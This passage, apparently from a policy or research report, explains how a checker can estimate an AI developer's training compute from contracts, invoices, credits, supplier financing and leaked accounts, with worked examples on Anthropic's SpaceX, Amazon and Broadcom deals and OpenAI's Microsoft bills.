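A total can also mix firm commitments with cancellable ones. Kahn's article gives "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX together, which is exactly the sum of October's three minimums and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. But the SpaceX figure is a maximum, under agreements that either side can cancel, so "at least" is wrong for nearly a third of the total. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment comes under arrangements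 that have termination rights or depend on conditions.

Announced figures can also differ from contractual minimums, and they aren't always higher. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $30 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, from November 2025, but Anthropic now owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion under an agreement signed that month. For Amazon, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes an April announcement of more than $100 billion over ten years and up to five gigawatts of capacity, which is close to the $110.0 billion minimum. For Google, an earlier press report of $200 billion over five years was well above the minimum in the prospectus, but Zinner found no way to tell whether the two figures covered the same agreements.

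A checker cares most about delivered capacity, because chips that haven't arrived can't train a model. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was late, according to Sean. The "five gigawatts" in the Amazon announcement is an upper limit to be reached over years.

EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in commitments, or about 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Roughly half is due after 2030, and the commitments run to 2045. Someone checking a model trained in 2026 can therefore ignore nearly all of this money and look at which chips Anthropic had that year.

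### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, rents out GPUs at its Colossus data centres in Memphis. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, but gave no price. Later that month, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was still arriving (quoted in Willison, 2026).

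It is tempting to put the two disclosures together and calculate a price. A month has about 730 hours, so:

**$1,250,000,000 ÷ (220,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $7.78 per GPU-hour**

This figure looks useful, and press coverage helped people reach it. In *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，"算力租赁"ARR高达260亿美元*, 董 described the $1.25 billion as rent for most of Colossus 1. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* mentioned the expansion to the second site but still listed the 220,000 GPUs alongside the new price.

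The divisor is wrong. The passage that Willison quoted covers capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", and the 220,000 GPUs are only those at the first site. Verdict's *anthropic secures spacex deal* explains that the companies had expanded the arrangement after the original announcement. SpaceX supplied the missing number in its final prospectus of June 12, which put the two sites together at about 325,000 GPUs, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. The same calculation now gives:

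**$1,250,000,000 ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $5.27 per GPU-hour**

The first price, $7.78 per GPU-hour, was 48% too high. For someone checking training compute, the resulting error in hours is worse than the error in dollars. At that price, the monthly fee appears to buy 160.6 million GPU-hours, but the contract covered about 237.3 million. A 16-bit run at 40% utilisation needs 70 million H100-hours to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A checker who made this mistake would miss 76.7 million hours each month, and so could overlook enough capacity to train a model above the threshold every month.

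Even $5.27 is not strictly the price of a GPU-hour, because the fee also pays for ordinary processors, storage and networking, according to the passage that robonomics quoted in *SpaceX*. The figure is an average over chips of different speeds, since the sites have more than one type of GPU, including the newer GB200s at Colossus II. It is also a price per hour available, so if Anthropic had left a tenth of the GPUs idle, each GPU-hour it used would have cost $5.86.

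By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX under new terms running into 2029. The fee would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. A September draft had put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Dividing the new monthly fee by June's 325,000 GPUs would give about $13 per GPU-hour, but this would repeat the original mistake because the higher fee presumably pays for more GPUs.

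The $120.5 billion is also far above the minimum. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel the relevant agreement on 90 days' notice. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that these terms were unchanged in Anthropic's November 10 filing. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic could leave both agreements by the end of May 2027. Six months at the full rate, from December to May, would cost about $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of the maximum.

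SpaceX's accounts are a better guide to what Anthropic has actually paid than either contract total. In the third quarter of 2026, a customer that SpaceX calls "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. If so, Anthropic was paying about $1.68 billion a month, more than the June rate and much less than the December one, as one would expect while capacity was still arriving. The quarterly sum is also very close to the $5 billion of short-term compute in Anthropic's own accounts. It is encouraging that the two companies' accounts seem to agree, though neither figure shows how many GPUs were running.

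The agreements remain private. When SEC staff asked whether it had considered filing them, SpaceX answered that they were ordinary business contracts and that, with a 90-day exit, its business didn't substantially depend on them. Anyone checking the agreements would have to get the signed copies, with every amendment, from one of the two companies.

Google's contract with SpaceX is much easier to use, because SpaceX disclosed the price and the number of chips together. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the contract covers about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 through June 2029. That allows at most 80.3 million GPU-hours a month, at about $11.46 each. 董 reported that if SpaceX failed to supply all the GPUs within a one-month grace period after September 30, Google could end the contract or accept fewer GPUs for a proportionally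 lower fee. If Google accepted fewer and was then billed $690 million a month, a checker could infer that about 82,500 GPUs had arrived.

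## Credits, equity-for-compute deals and supplier finance

Google's payments to SpaceX can show how many GPUs have arrived because Google pays cash at a price SpaceX has disclosed. Many AI developers pay for part of their computing in other ways. Some providers give them credits to use instead of cash, or charge them low prices as part of a deal for shares. Some suppliers lend them the money to pay the supplier's own bills. These arrangements change the sums on a bill, but not the number of hours a chip is available. If the provider still meters the usage, a checker can count the hours in the export and ignore who paid for them.

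### How a credit reaches the invoice

The hypothetical developer's price is $2.50 per GPU-hour, and its provider has granted it $80 million of credits. The provider meters the servers as usual and multiplies the 44.2 million hours by the price, which gives charges of $110.6 million. It then sets the credits against those charges and sends an invoice for the remaining $30.6 million. A checker who has only the invoice might divide that by the price:

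**$30.6 million ÷ $2.50 = 12.2 million GPU-hours**

The result of 12.2 million H100-hours is too low by a factor of 3.6, since the real figure is 44.2 million. The claimed run needs 35.4 million, so the checker would think the developer had rented about a third of the chips it says it used. The checker would also rule out a run above California's threshold, which needs at least 14.0 million H100-hours, even though the real figure is high enough for one.

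Credits can also distort the dates. According to Google Cloud's *Structure of Standard data export*, promotional credits count as a form of payment and reduce the bill automatically. Suppose the developer's 90 days fell into three equal billing periods, each with charges of $36.9 million. The credits would cover the first two periods completely and a little of the third. The developer's bank statements would show a single payment of $30.6 million, as if it had rented the cluster for only 25 days.

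The export avoids both errors. In Google's format, a usage row has separate fields for the quantity, the cost and any credits. While the credits lasted, a row for eight of the developer's GPU-hours would have a cost of $20 and a credit of $20, but the quantity would still be eight. The FOCUS format, as Microsoft describes it, puts credits in separate rows, so the usual filter for usage rows removes them.

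Some exports may not show the credits. *Moving from FOCUS 1.0 preview to FOCUS 1.0*, a guide to an early version of the format, warned that Azure's cost data didn't include them. That may have changed, but a checker who finds $110.6 million in the export and $30.6 million on the invoice should ask about credits before suspecting fraud.

The checker still needs the credit ledger, the provider's record of each credit it granted and when the customer used it. With the ledger, the checker can add the $80 million back to the invoice. Adding it to the export's cost column instead would count the credits twice, because in Google's format that column already holds the cost before credits. The total would then be $190.6 million, or 76.2 million GPU-hours, which at 40% utilisation in 16-bit is 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer would wrongly appear to have crossed California's threshold.

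A checker also has to identify the type of each credit. Google records promotional grants and several discounts in the same field, and a separate code identifies the type. From January 21, 2026, one of those discounts, for customers who commit to a minimum spend, appears as a lower price instead of a credit, according to Google Cloud's *Billing data and SKU updates for spend-based CUDs*. Credits may therefore shrink in an export that spans that date, even though the customer's terms are the same. In some services, a "credit" is instead the unit of price. The FinOps Foundation allows for contracts priced in credits or tokens, and a checker can't divide those amounts by a dollar price.

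After the $80 million of credits, the developer's effective price is 69 cents per GPU-hour. A billing column with "effective" in its name may not show this price. Google's `price.effective_price` includes negotiated discounts but not credits, so here it would be $2.50. In FOCUS, `EffectiveCost` reflects discounts and spreads upfront fees over time. The better column to compare with the invoice is `BilledCost`, which Microsoft describes as the amount that appears there.

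### When the hours disappear too

Counting GPU-hours works only if the provider records them. A provider might give a developer free use of part of a cluster as its side of an investment deal, and never connect that part to the billing system. If 512 of the developer's 2,560 servers were provided this way, the billing export would show 35.4 million GPU-hours, exactly enough for the claimed run, and omit the other 8.8 million. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the missing hours could provide 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train another model above the European threshold.

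A flat allowance can have the same effect. Instead of granting $80 million in credits, the provider could let the developer use the equivalent 32 million GPU-hours (at $2.50 each) for free and meter only the excess. The export and the calculation from the invoice would then both show 12.2 million hours, understating usage by 32 million.

With set-off, two companies that owe each other money subtract one debt from the other and pay only the difference. If the provider owed the developer $80 million for another service, the developer could settle its $110.6 million bill by paying $30.6 million. The export and the invoice would still be complete if the provider produced them in the usual way. But if the companies exchanged only a statement of the difference, the checker would have neither the hours nor the full charge.

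The same $80 million can therefore leave quite different records:

| How the developer gets the $80 million | GPU-hours in the export | Invoice | Cash paid to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits against metered usage | 44.2 million | $30.6 million | $30.6 million |
| 32 million free hours, with only the excess metered | 12.2 million | $30.6 million | $30.6 million |
| Set-off, with a full invoice | 44.2 million | $110.6 million | $30.6 million |
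| Investment in cash | 44.2 million | $110.6 million | $110.6 million |

### Training paid for with credits

Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI is the best-known case of a provider investing through credits. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025) cites one unnamed source, who said that OpenAI paid for most of its training with credits Microsoft had awarded as part of the investment. The source said OpenAI paid for inference, the running of finished models for users, largely in cash. OpenAI declined to comment, and Microsoft didn't respond.

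If it is right, cash payments would be a particularly bad guide to OpenAI's training, because they leave out the spending a checker wants to measure. Earlier press reports put OpenAI's total computing costs for 2024 at about $5.6 billion. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* gives $3.77 billion for inference that year, based on documents obtained by the blogger Ed Zitron. The remaining $1.8 billion or so would have to cover training and all other computing, although the two figures come from different sources and may not be comparable. Cash records would include most of the $3.77 billion and perhaps very little of the $1.8 billion.

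If a developer spends its credits mainly on training, the credit ledger shows roughly how much it trained and when, which an ordinary bill can't. The checker would have to confirm with the developer that the credits went mainly to training, since nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI could use them only for that.

Start-up programmes work in the same way on a smaller scale. Google's export records free trials, marketing credits and other grants under the same promotional code. Such credits are rarely large enough to matter for a compute threshold. A grant of $1 million buys 400,000 GPU-hours at the developer's price, or about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A start-up would need about $17.6 million in credits to reach even the European threshold.

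A GPU-for-equity programme, in which an investor supplies computing time in exchange for shares in a start-up, can be harder to check. If the investor rents the chips from a cloud provider, the provider bills the investor, and the start-up may have no invoice or billing export. An estimate of the start-up's compute based on its own payments would then be zero. The checker would need the investor's billing export and a record of which servers each start-up used.

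### Circular spending and private discounts

Most of what the public knows about the older partnerships comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer-protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Anthropic to hand over documents about their deals. The FTC's 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, uses what they submitted up to September 2024. The deals have grown much larger since, so the report's dollar figures are out of date, but the internal documents it quotes are still valuable.

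FTC staff found that the contracts required the developers to spend a large part of each provider's investment on that provider's cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending". According to the public figures in their report, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment that came with Amazon's latest investment. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and spending commitments as linked, although one provider had said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate deals. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

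Circular spending doesn't by itself make a bill misleading. If a provider invests $1 billion in cash and the developer spends $800 million of it on the provider's servers, the invoices total $800 million. But when the companies negotiate shares and computing together, the hourly price may reflect the terms of the share deal. FTC staff found that some discounts for AI partners were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but couldn't tell how they compared with the private discounts that other big customers get.

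Even advertised discounts can make an estimate of compute far too low. In the report's example, Google takes about 56% off the price of some GPU servers for a three-year commitment. A checker who divided that customer's bill by the full hourly price would count only about 44% of the hours the customer bought.

A smaller discount could be harder to notice. Suppose the hypothetical developer had no credits but had given its provider shares in return for a price of $2.00 per GPU-hour. Its bill would be $88.5 million. The checker would divide that by the public price of $2.50 and get 35.4 million GPU-hours, the same number the developer claimed. The checker would then think the bill confirmed the claim and miss the other 8.8 million hours.

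Correcting a bill for these deals requires the customer's rate card, which lists the prices it actually pays for each product. There may be no public price to compare these with. For example, Microsoft announced in 2020 that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. Discounts can also affect how much capacity a customer leaves idle. One provider complained in an internal document about a few large customers with steep discounts on scarce GPUs, and about "hoarding behavior".

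### Milestones and set-off at Amazon

Under an April 2026 agreement, Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic gives Amazon shares or notes in return and still owes its cloud bills in full, so the financing doesn't distort estimates based on invoices the way Microsoft's credits can. It could still distort estimates based on news reports, where the same $5 billion can appear once as Amazon's investment and again as Anthropic's spending.

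A payment under this agreement might even be evidence that chips had arrived, depending on who has to meet the milestones. Zinner describes them as targets for Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), which works from Amazon's quarterly report, describes them as deliveries of computing by Amazon. If the second description is right, each $5 billion that became available would show that Amazon had delivered another block of capacity by that date, but not how large the block was. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the public copy of the agreement leaves out the capacity units.

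Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but access to that money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, so a payment would be weaker evidence of new capacity.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon's cloud business sells Claude to its own customers (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*), which could explain why it would owe Anthropic money. The deduction would reduce Amazon's payments to Anthropic but not Anthropic's computing bills.

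A checker who knew only that the loans could be repaid by set-off might wrongly add $6.2 billion to Anthropic's computing costs. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, that would add about 2.5 billion accelerator-hours that nobody had supplied. The checker therefore has to read the set-off clause to see which debts the companies can subtract.

Net payments can be much smaller than gross ones, as OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft pays OpenAI about 20% of the revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The leaked figure for OpenAI's payments in 2024 was $493.8 million, which TechCrunch's source said was net of Microsoft's payments. The news site The Information had put OpenAI's revenue that year at around $4 billion, 20% of which is $800 million. If both figures are right, the net payment was nearly 40% smaller than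 the gross one. These are shares of revenue, not computing bills, but someone who estimated computing from net payments could underestimate it in the same way.

### Chip rent without cash

Supplier finance can remove the cash payment. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for a quarterly fee. Under an agreement effective March 31, 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) from Anthropic to cover that fee. Rijo quotes the rule that no amount drawn on a note may "be paid in cash". Anthropic's bank statements wouldn't show the fees covered by notes, so an estimate of compute based on cash payments would be too low and could miss all of the leased chips.

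Estimating the number of chips from the size of the debt would give too high a figure, because the debt includes interest. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.31 billion after three. A checker who mistook the three-year balance for rent would overstate the number of chips by 31%. The lease is a better source, because it should list what equipment Broadcom supplied and when. The public copies omit the prices of the chip pods (large groups of connected chips), so a checker would need the full version to connect the rent to a number of chips.

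A chip maker can also invest in a developer that rents its chips from another company. According to Nolan, Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Anthropic gets Nvidia chips through SpaceX. Anthropic can use Nvidia's money to pay such a provider, but the investment doesn't appear on the bill, and the hours and charges are the same as they would be with any other investor's money.

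Shares can also move from the supplier to the customer, often as warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filings include a warrant from one of its lessors, valued at $1.128 billion, but don't name the lessor. A warrant works like a rebate if the customer agrees to a higher price in return. For example, the hypothetical developer might pay $3.00 per GPU-hour and receive warrants worth 50 cents per hour. Its bill would be $132.7 million, and dividing that by the usual $2.50 would give 53.1 million hours, which is 20% too many.

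### Documents that correct the estimate

Bills and exports rarely show these arrangements, so the checker has to ask for other documents. The most important may be a side letter, a separate agreement that changes the terms of the main contract. It could be the only record of a promise of free servers, for example. The FTC's order to the five companies is a useful model because it covered "term sheet, schedules, attachments, side letters" as well as the agreements. Company accounts may also include a related-party note, which describes dealings with owners and other connected companies.

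| Arrangement | Likely error in an estimate from money | Document that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Too few hours | Credit ledger |
| Low price in a deal for shares | Too few hours at the public price | Rate card |
| Warrants for the customer | Too many hours if the price is higher in return | Warrant agreement or side letter |
| Set-off against the computing bill | Too few hours from cash payments | Full invoice and the set-off clause |
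| Notes in place of rent | Too few hours from cash, too many from the debt | Equipment lease |
| Financing released at milestones | Too many hours if the investment is counted as spending | Financing agreement or related-party note |
| Free capacity outside the billing system | Too few hours, in the export as well | Side letter and delivery records |

A related-party note can leave out the most important relationships. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by its business partners. Its prospectus defines major holders and related persons by voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that this definition leaves Amazon and Google out of the sections meant to show related parties. Their deals appear elsewhere in the prospectus.

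A checker should therefore read the suppliers' filings too. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed in 2026 and counted 18 relationships. The two sides named each other in only four of them. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus didn't mention Akamai. Press releases can fill some gaps. A Broadcom filing about chip financing referred only to "a customer", but Broadcom's announcement of the same deal named Anthropic.

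When part of the payment is in shares or convertible notes, a checker may be unable to calculate an exact effective price even with every document. On September 30, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the two companies measure from different positions, but this $15.7 billion gap is larger than the average of $11.0 billion a year that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. A checker who used the value of the notes to estimate the price of an hour of compute could get very different answers, which is another reason to count the hours directly.

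### What an investing provider learns

A provider that has invested in a developer may know things about the developer's computing that an ordinary supplier doesn't. FTC staff found that providers received confidential information about their partners' finances and model performance, and at least one contract required the developer to share it. One provider saw weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what AI infrastructure would be needed.

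The partnerships gave providers access to model specifications and development methods, and at least one let employees work in the other company's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology. An engineer who had helped with a training run might well know its number format and utilisation, neither of which is on an invoice. The report often describes a single partnership without naming it, so a checker can't assume that every investing provider has such knowledge.

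The checker would also have to allow for the provider's financial interest in the developer's success. Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon by 2036.

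## Estimating hours when only the money is known

Most outsiders who estimate a developer's compute never see a usage export or a credit ledger. They have a spending total, usually from a leak, a prospectus or a news report, and have to work back to hours:

**accelerator-hours = spending × share spent on accelerators ÷ effective price per hour**

The share is below 100% when the total also includes storage, databases and ordinary processors. Outsiders rarely know the share or the price, so they need a range for each.

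Suppose a newspaper learns that the hypothetical developer's cloud charges came to $110.6 million, but not what the money bought. An outsider might guess that 70% to 100% of it went on H100s, at $1.30 to $4.00 an hour:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on H100s | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Price per GPU-hour | $4.00 | $2.50 | $1.30 |
| GPU-hours | 19.4 million | 37.6 million | 85.1 million |
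| FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | 2.8 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The range includes the true figure of 44.2 million hours but is too wide to be much use, even though the outsider knows the spending exactly. Its top is 4.4 times its bottom, and California's threshold of 10^26 falls between them.

Combining the extremes like this exaggerates the uncertainty a little, because the two guesses are unlikely to both be as wrong as possible in the same direction. A better way is to draw random values from a range for each input and report the interval that contains 90% of the results, as the research group Epoch AI does when it estimates developers' computing power (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

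### What an hour costs

The price depends on the chip, the length of the contract and the date of signing. Epoch quotes prices for three-year rentals in August 2025, from surveys by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. It also converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak 8-bit speed with the H100's. Putting the two together gives a price that a checker can use for a mixed fleet:

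| Nvidia chip | Price per chip-hour | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | 1.00 | $1.30 |
| H200 | $1.60 | 1.00 | $1.60 |
| GB200 | $3.30 | 2.53 | $1.30 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | 2.53 | $1.57 |

A checker who divided a bill for GB200s by $3.30 and treated the result as H100-hours would miss 60% of the compute.

Shorter contracts usually cost more per hour. Epoch puts one-year H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024. Large developers tend to sign longer contracts, with five years typical according to SemiAnalysis, and a five-year price could be lower than the three-year prices above.

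GPU-hour prices then rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same rise would have taken three-year H100 contracts from $1.30 to about $1.70. Some buyers paid far more. Google is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, on a contract of nearly three years. Epoch presumes that these GPUs are Blackwells, the generation that includes the GB200, and counts them as about 280,000 H100-equivalents. On that count, Google is paying $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, around three times the 2025 prices.

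The price has to match the date of the contract, which may be years before the bill. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified to a 2026 compute budget of $50 billion, about triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch. If OpenAI paid 30% more for every hour than in 2025, its hours would grow only 2.4 times. But much of its capacity comes under older contracts, presumably at older prices, so applying the 2026 price to all of it would undercount the hours.

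The method can work quite well with good inputs. Epoch applied it to press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, then compared the results with a separate estimate based on the electrical capacity OpenAI had disclosed. For the end of 2025, the spending-based estimate was 1.64 million H100-equivalents and the capacity-based estimate was 1.74 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000 respectively. The spending-based range for 2025 ran from 1.14 million to 2.41 million, so the close match was partly luck. Epoch relies on the capacity figures where it has them.

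### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development (R&D) and $6.05 billion was cost of revenue, the cost of providing a company's products. Zitron thinks the R&D figure is most likely the cost of training models, which is a reasonable guess based on the label.

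The Financial Times verified the documents independently. OpenAI declined to comment, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). These sums are expenses, although press accounts, including these two, say that OpenAI "paid" them. OpenAI still had liabilities to Microsoft of $3.64 billion at the end of the year, so its bank records would give a different total.

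If all $10.59 billion went on accelerators, it would buy 2.6 to 5.3 billion H100-equivalent hours at $2 to $4 per hour. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, that is about 4 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 38 to 75 times California's threshold.

Even 5.3 billion hours isn't a strict maximum, because some 2025 prices were well below $2. At $1.30, the same money would buy 8.1 billion hours. We can check that figure against Epoch's electricity estimates, which suggest that OpenAI's fleet grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. Depending on how the growth was spread over the year, the fleet averaged roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million, which would provide 8 to 9 billion hours for all of OpenAI's work. If research had used 8.1 billion of those hours, almost none would have been left to run ChatGPT.

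Dividing Microsoft's $16.6 billion for R&D and cost of revenue by those 8 to 9 billion hours gives a price of about $1.80 to $2.10 an hour. At that price, the R&D money bought roughly 5 to 6 billion hours. This assumes that Microsoft supplied nearly the whole fleet. If Oracle or CoreWeave supplied a large share, Microsoft provided fewer hours at a higher price.

None of this shows whether any single run crossed 10^26 FLOP. Such a run needs about 70 million H100-hours, only 1% to 3% of what the R&D money could have bought at $2 to $4 an hour. OpenAI could have trained dozens of models above the threshold or spent the whole sum on smaller experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives some support to the second possibility, citing an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

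### The Azure leak doesn't fit the accounts

The two leaks give very different figures for OpenAI's inference, which makes it hard to estimate training costs by subtracting inference from the total computing bill.

The earlier leak came from documents about OpenAI's use of Azure. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* put inference spending at $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The accounts show $6.05 billion of cost of revenue to Microsoft for the whole year. Inference spending had risen each quarter, reaching $3.65 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be $12.3 billion, about twice the figure in the accounts.

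The mismatch isn't confined to 2025, either:

| Period | Inference on Azure, from the earlier leak | OpenAI's cost of revenue, all suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.77 billion | $2.65 billion (audited) |
| January to June 2025 | $5.02 billion | $2.5 billion (press report) |
| All of 2025 | $12.3 billion (if the fourth quarter matched the third) | $7.5 billion (audited) |

The gap is in the same direction each time, so it looks more like a difference in definitions than a typing error. Late payment can't explain it, because the Azure figures are on an accrual basis, which counts each cost in the quarter OpenAI incurred it.

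The cost of serving free users might explain part of the $6.3 billion gap. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay. A company could count the cost of serving the rest as marketing and keep it out of cost of revenue. But OpenAI's sales and marketing expenses to Microsoft were only $527 million, so this could explain at most about a twelfth of the gap. OpenAI may not classify the cost this way at all. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates free-tier inference at about $2.9 billion and treats it as already reducing the gross margin, which would put it inside cost of revenue.

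The R&D expense is the only one large enough to contain the missing money. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of practice answers. Researchers also run models to test them and to write synthetic training data. A cloud provider might class all of this as inference because it involves running a model, while an accountant classes it as research. If that explains the whole gap, $6.3 billion of the $10.59 billion was inference of this kind and $4.3 billion was everything else. An outsider who subtracted all "inference" from the bill would then remove work that SB 53 counts as training, including reinforcement learning.

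Another possible explanation for the gap is that the Azure figures include the computing Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch says that before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from those sales and didn't pay for the computing. Epoch thinks this extra capacity could equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. A quarter of $16.3 billion is about $4 billion, so including it could produce much of the gap. However, Zitron presents the figures as OpenAI's own spending, which counts against this explanation.

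Credits could make the figures differ if the Azure documents list charges before credits and the accounts list them after. But according to TechCrunch's source, OpenAI used its credits mainly for training, so they should have reduced the R&D figure more than the cost of revenue. An unrecorded discount on inference would fit the figures better, though nobody has reported one.

The Azure documents may also be incomplete, or Zitron may have misread them. They record $865.9 million of revenue-share payments to Microsoft for the same nine months. At the agreed 20%, that implies revenue of $4.3 billion, but the accounts show $13.07 billion for the full year. TechCrunch's source said the payments were net of what Microsoft owed OpenAI, but according to the accounts, Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in all of 2025. Adding that back raises the implied revenue to $5.8 billion. That would leave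 $7.2 billion for the last quarter, but according to TechSpot, monthly revenue was still only approaching $2 billion at the end of the year. So the documents seem to leave out some of the revenue share or to use a definition of it that Zitron didn't know about.

Zitron discussed the Azure data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. Zitron also admitted being unable to reconcile the figures with other reports. The audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified, deserve more weight. Sacra, a private-market research firm, gives a third figure of $8.4 billion for inference in 2025. That is more than the accounts' entire cost of revenue but less than the Azure documents' total for nine months, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

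It is therefore unclear how much of the Azure bill paid for training. Estimates range from $4.3 billion to $10.59 billion, and the true figure could be lower if the R&D label also covers other services. This hardly affects the threshold question, because even $4.3 billion at $4 an hour buys 1.1 billion GPU-hours, enough for 15 runs of 10^26 FLOP. It matters a great deal for estimates of OpenAI's total training compute. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, and a public prospectus might explain how it classifies these costs.

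### Anthropic's AWS bills

The leaked figures for Anthropic are more detailed but less well supported. Zitron's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* lists Anthropic's AWS spending for every month from January 2024 ($52.9 million) to September 2025 ($518.9 million). The total was $1.36 billion for 2024 and $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025.

These sums include everything Anthropic bought from AWS, including storage and databases. They are cash payments after discounts and credits, so an estimate of hours from them may be too low. They leave out Google Cloud, which is a serious omission. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (2025) says that a large share of Anthropic's cloud spending went to Google.

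Epoch assumes that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. The range allows for long contracts and for cheaper chips such as Trainium2, which counts as about two-thirds of an H100. If the same prices held in 2025 and 70% to 100% of the money went on accelerators, the $2.66 billion spent with one supplier over nine months bought between 0.7 billion and 1.8 billion hours. That is again far more than one training run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

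Zitron attributes the AWS figures to unnamed people with direct knowledge of the billing, and says that other sources confirmed them. No outlet seems to have verified them independently, the way the Financial Times verified OpenAI's accounts. The best available check is Anthropic's prospectus. According to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), Reuters saw a draft and reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024.

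If AWS spending stayed at September's level for the rest of the year, the year's AWS bill was about $4.2 billion, leaving $3.1 billion for Google and everyone else. For 2024, a third of $7.33 billion is $2.4 billion, and AWS would account for a little over half of that. Both splits are believable given what SemiAnalysis says about Google. But this is a weak test, because AWS figures a third lower would also have fitted under Anthropic's totals and left a plausible amount for Google.

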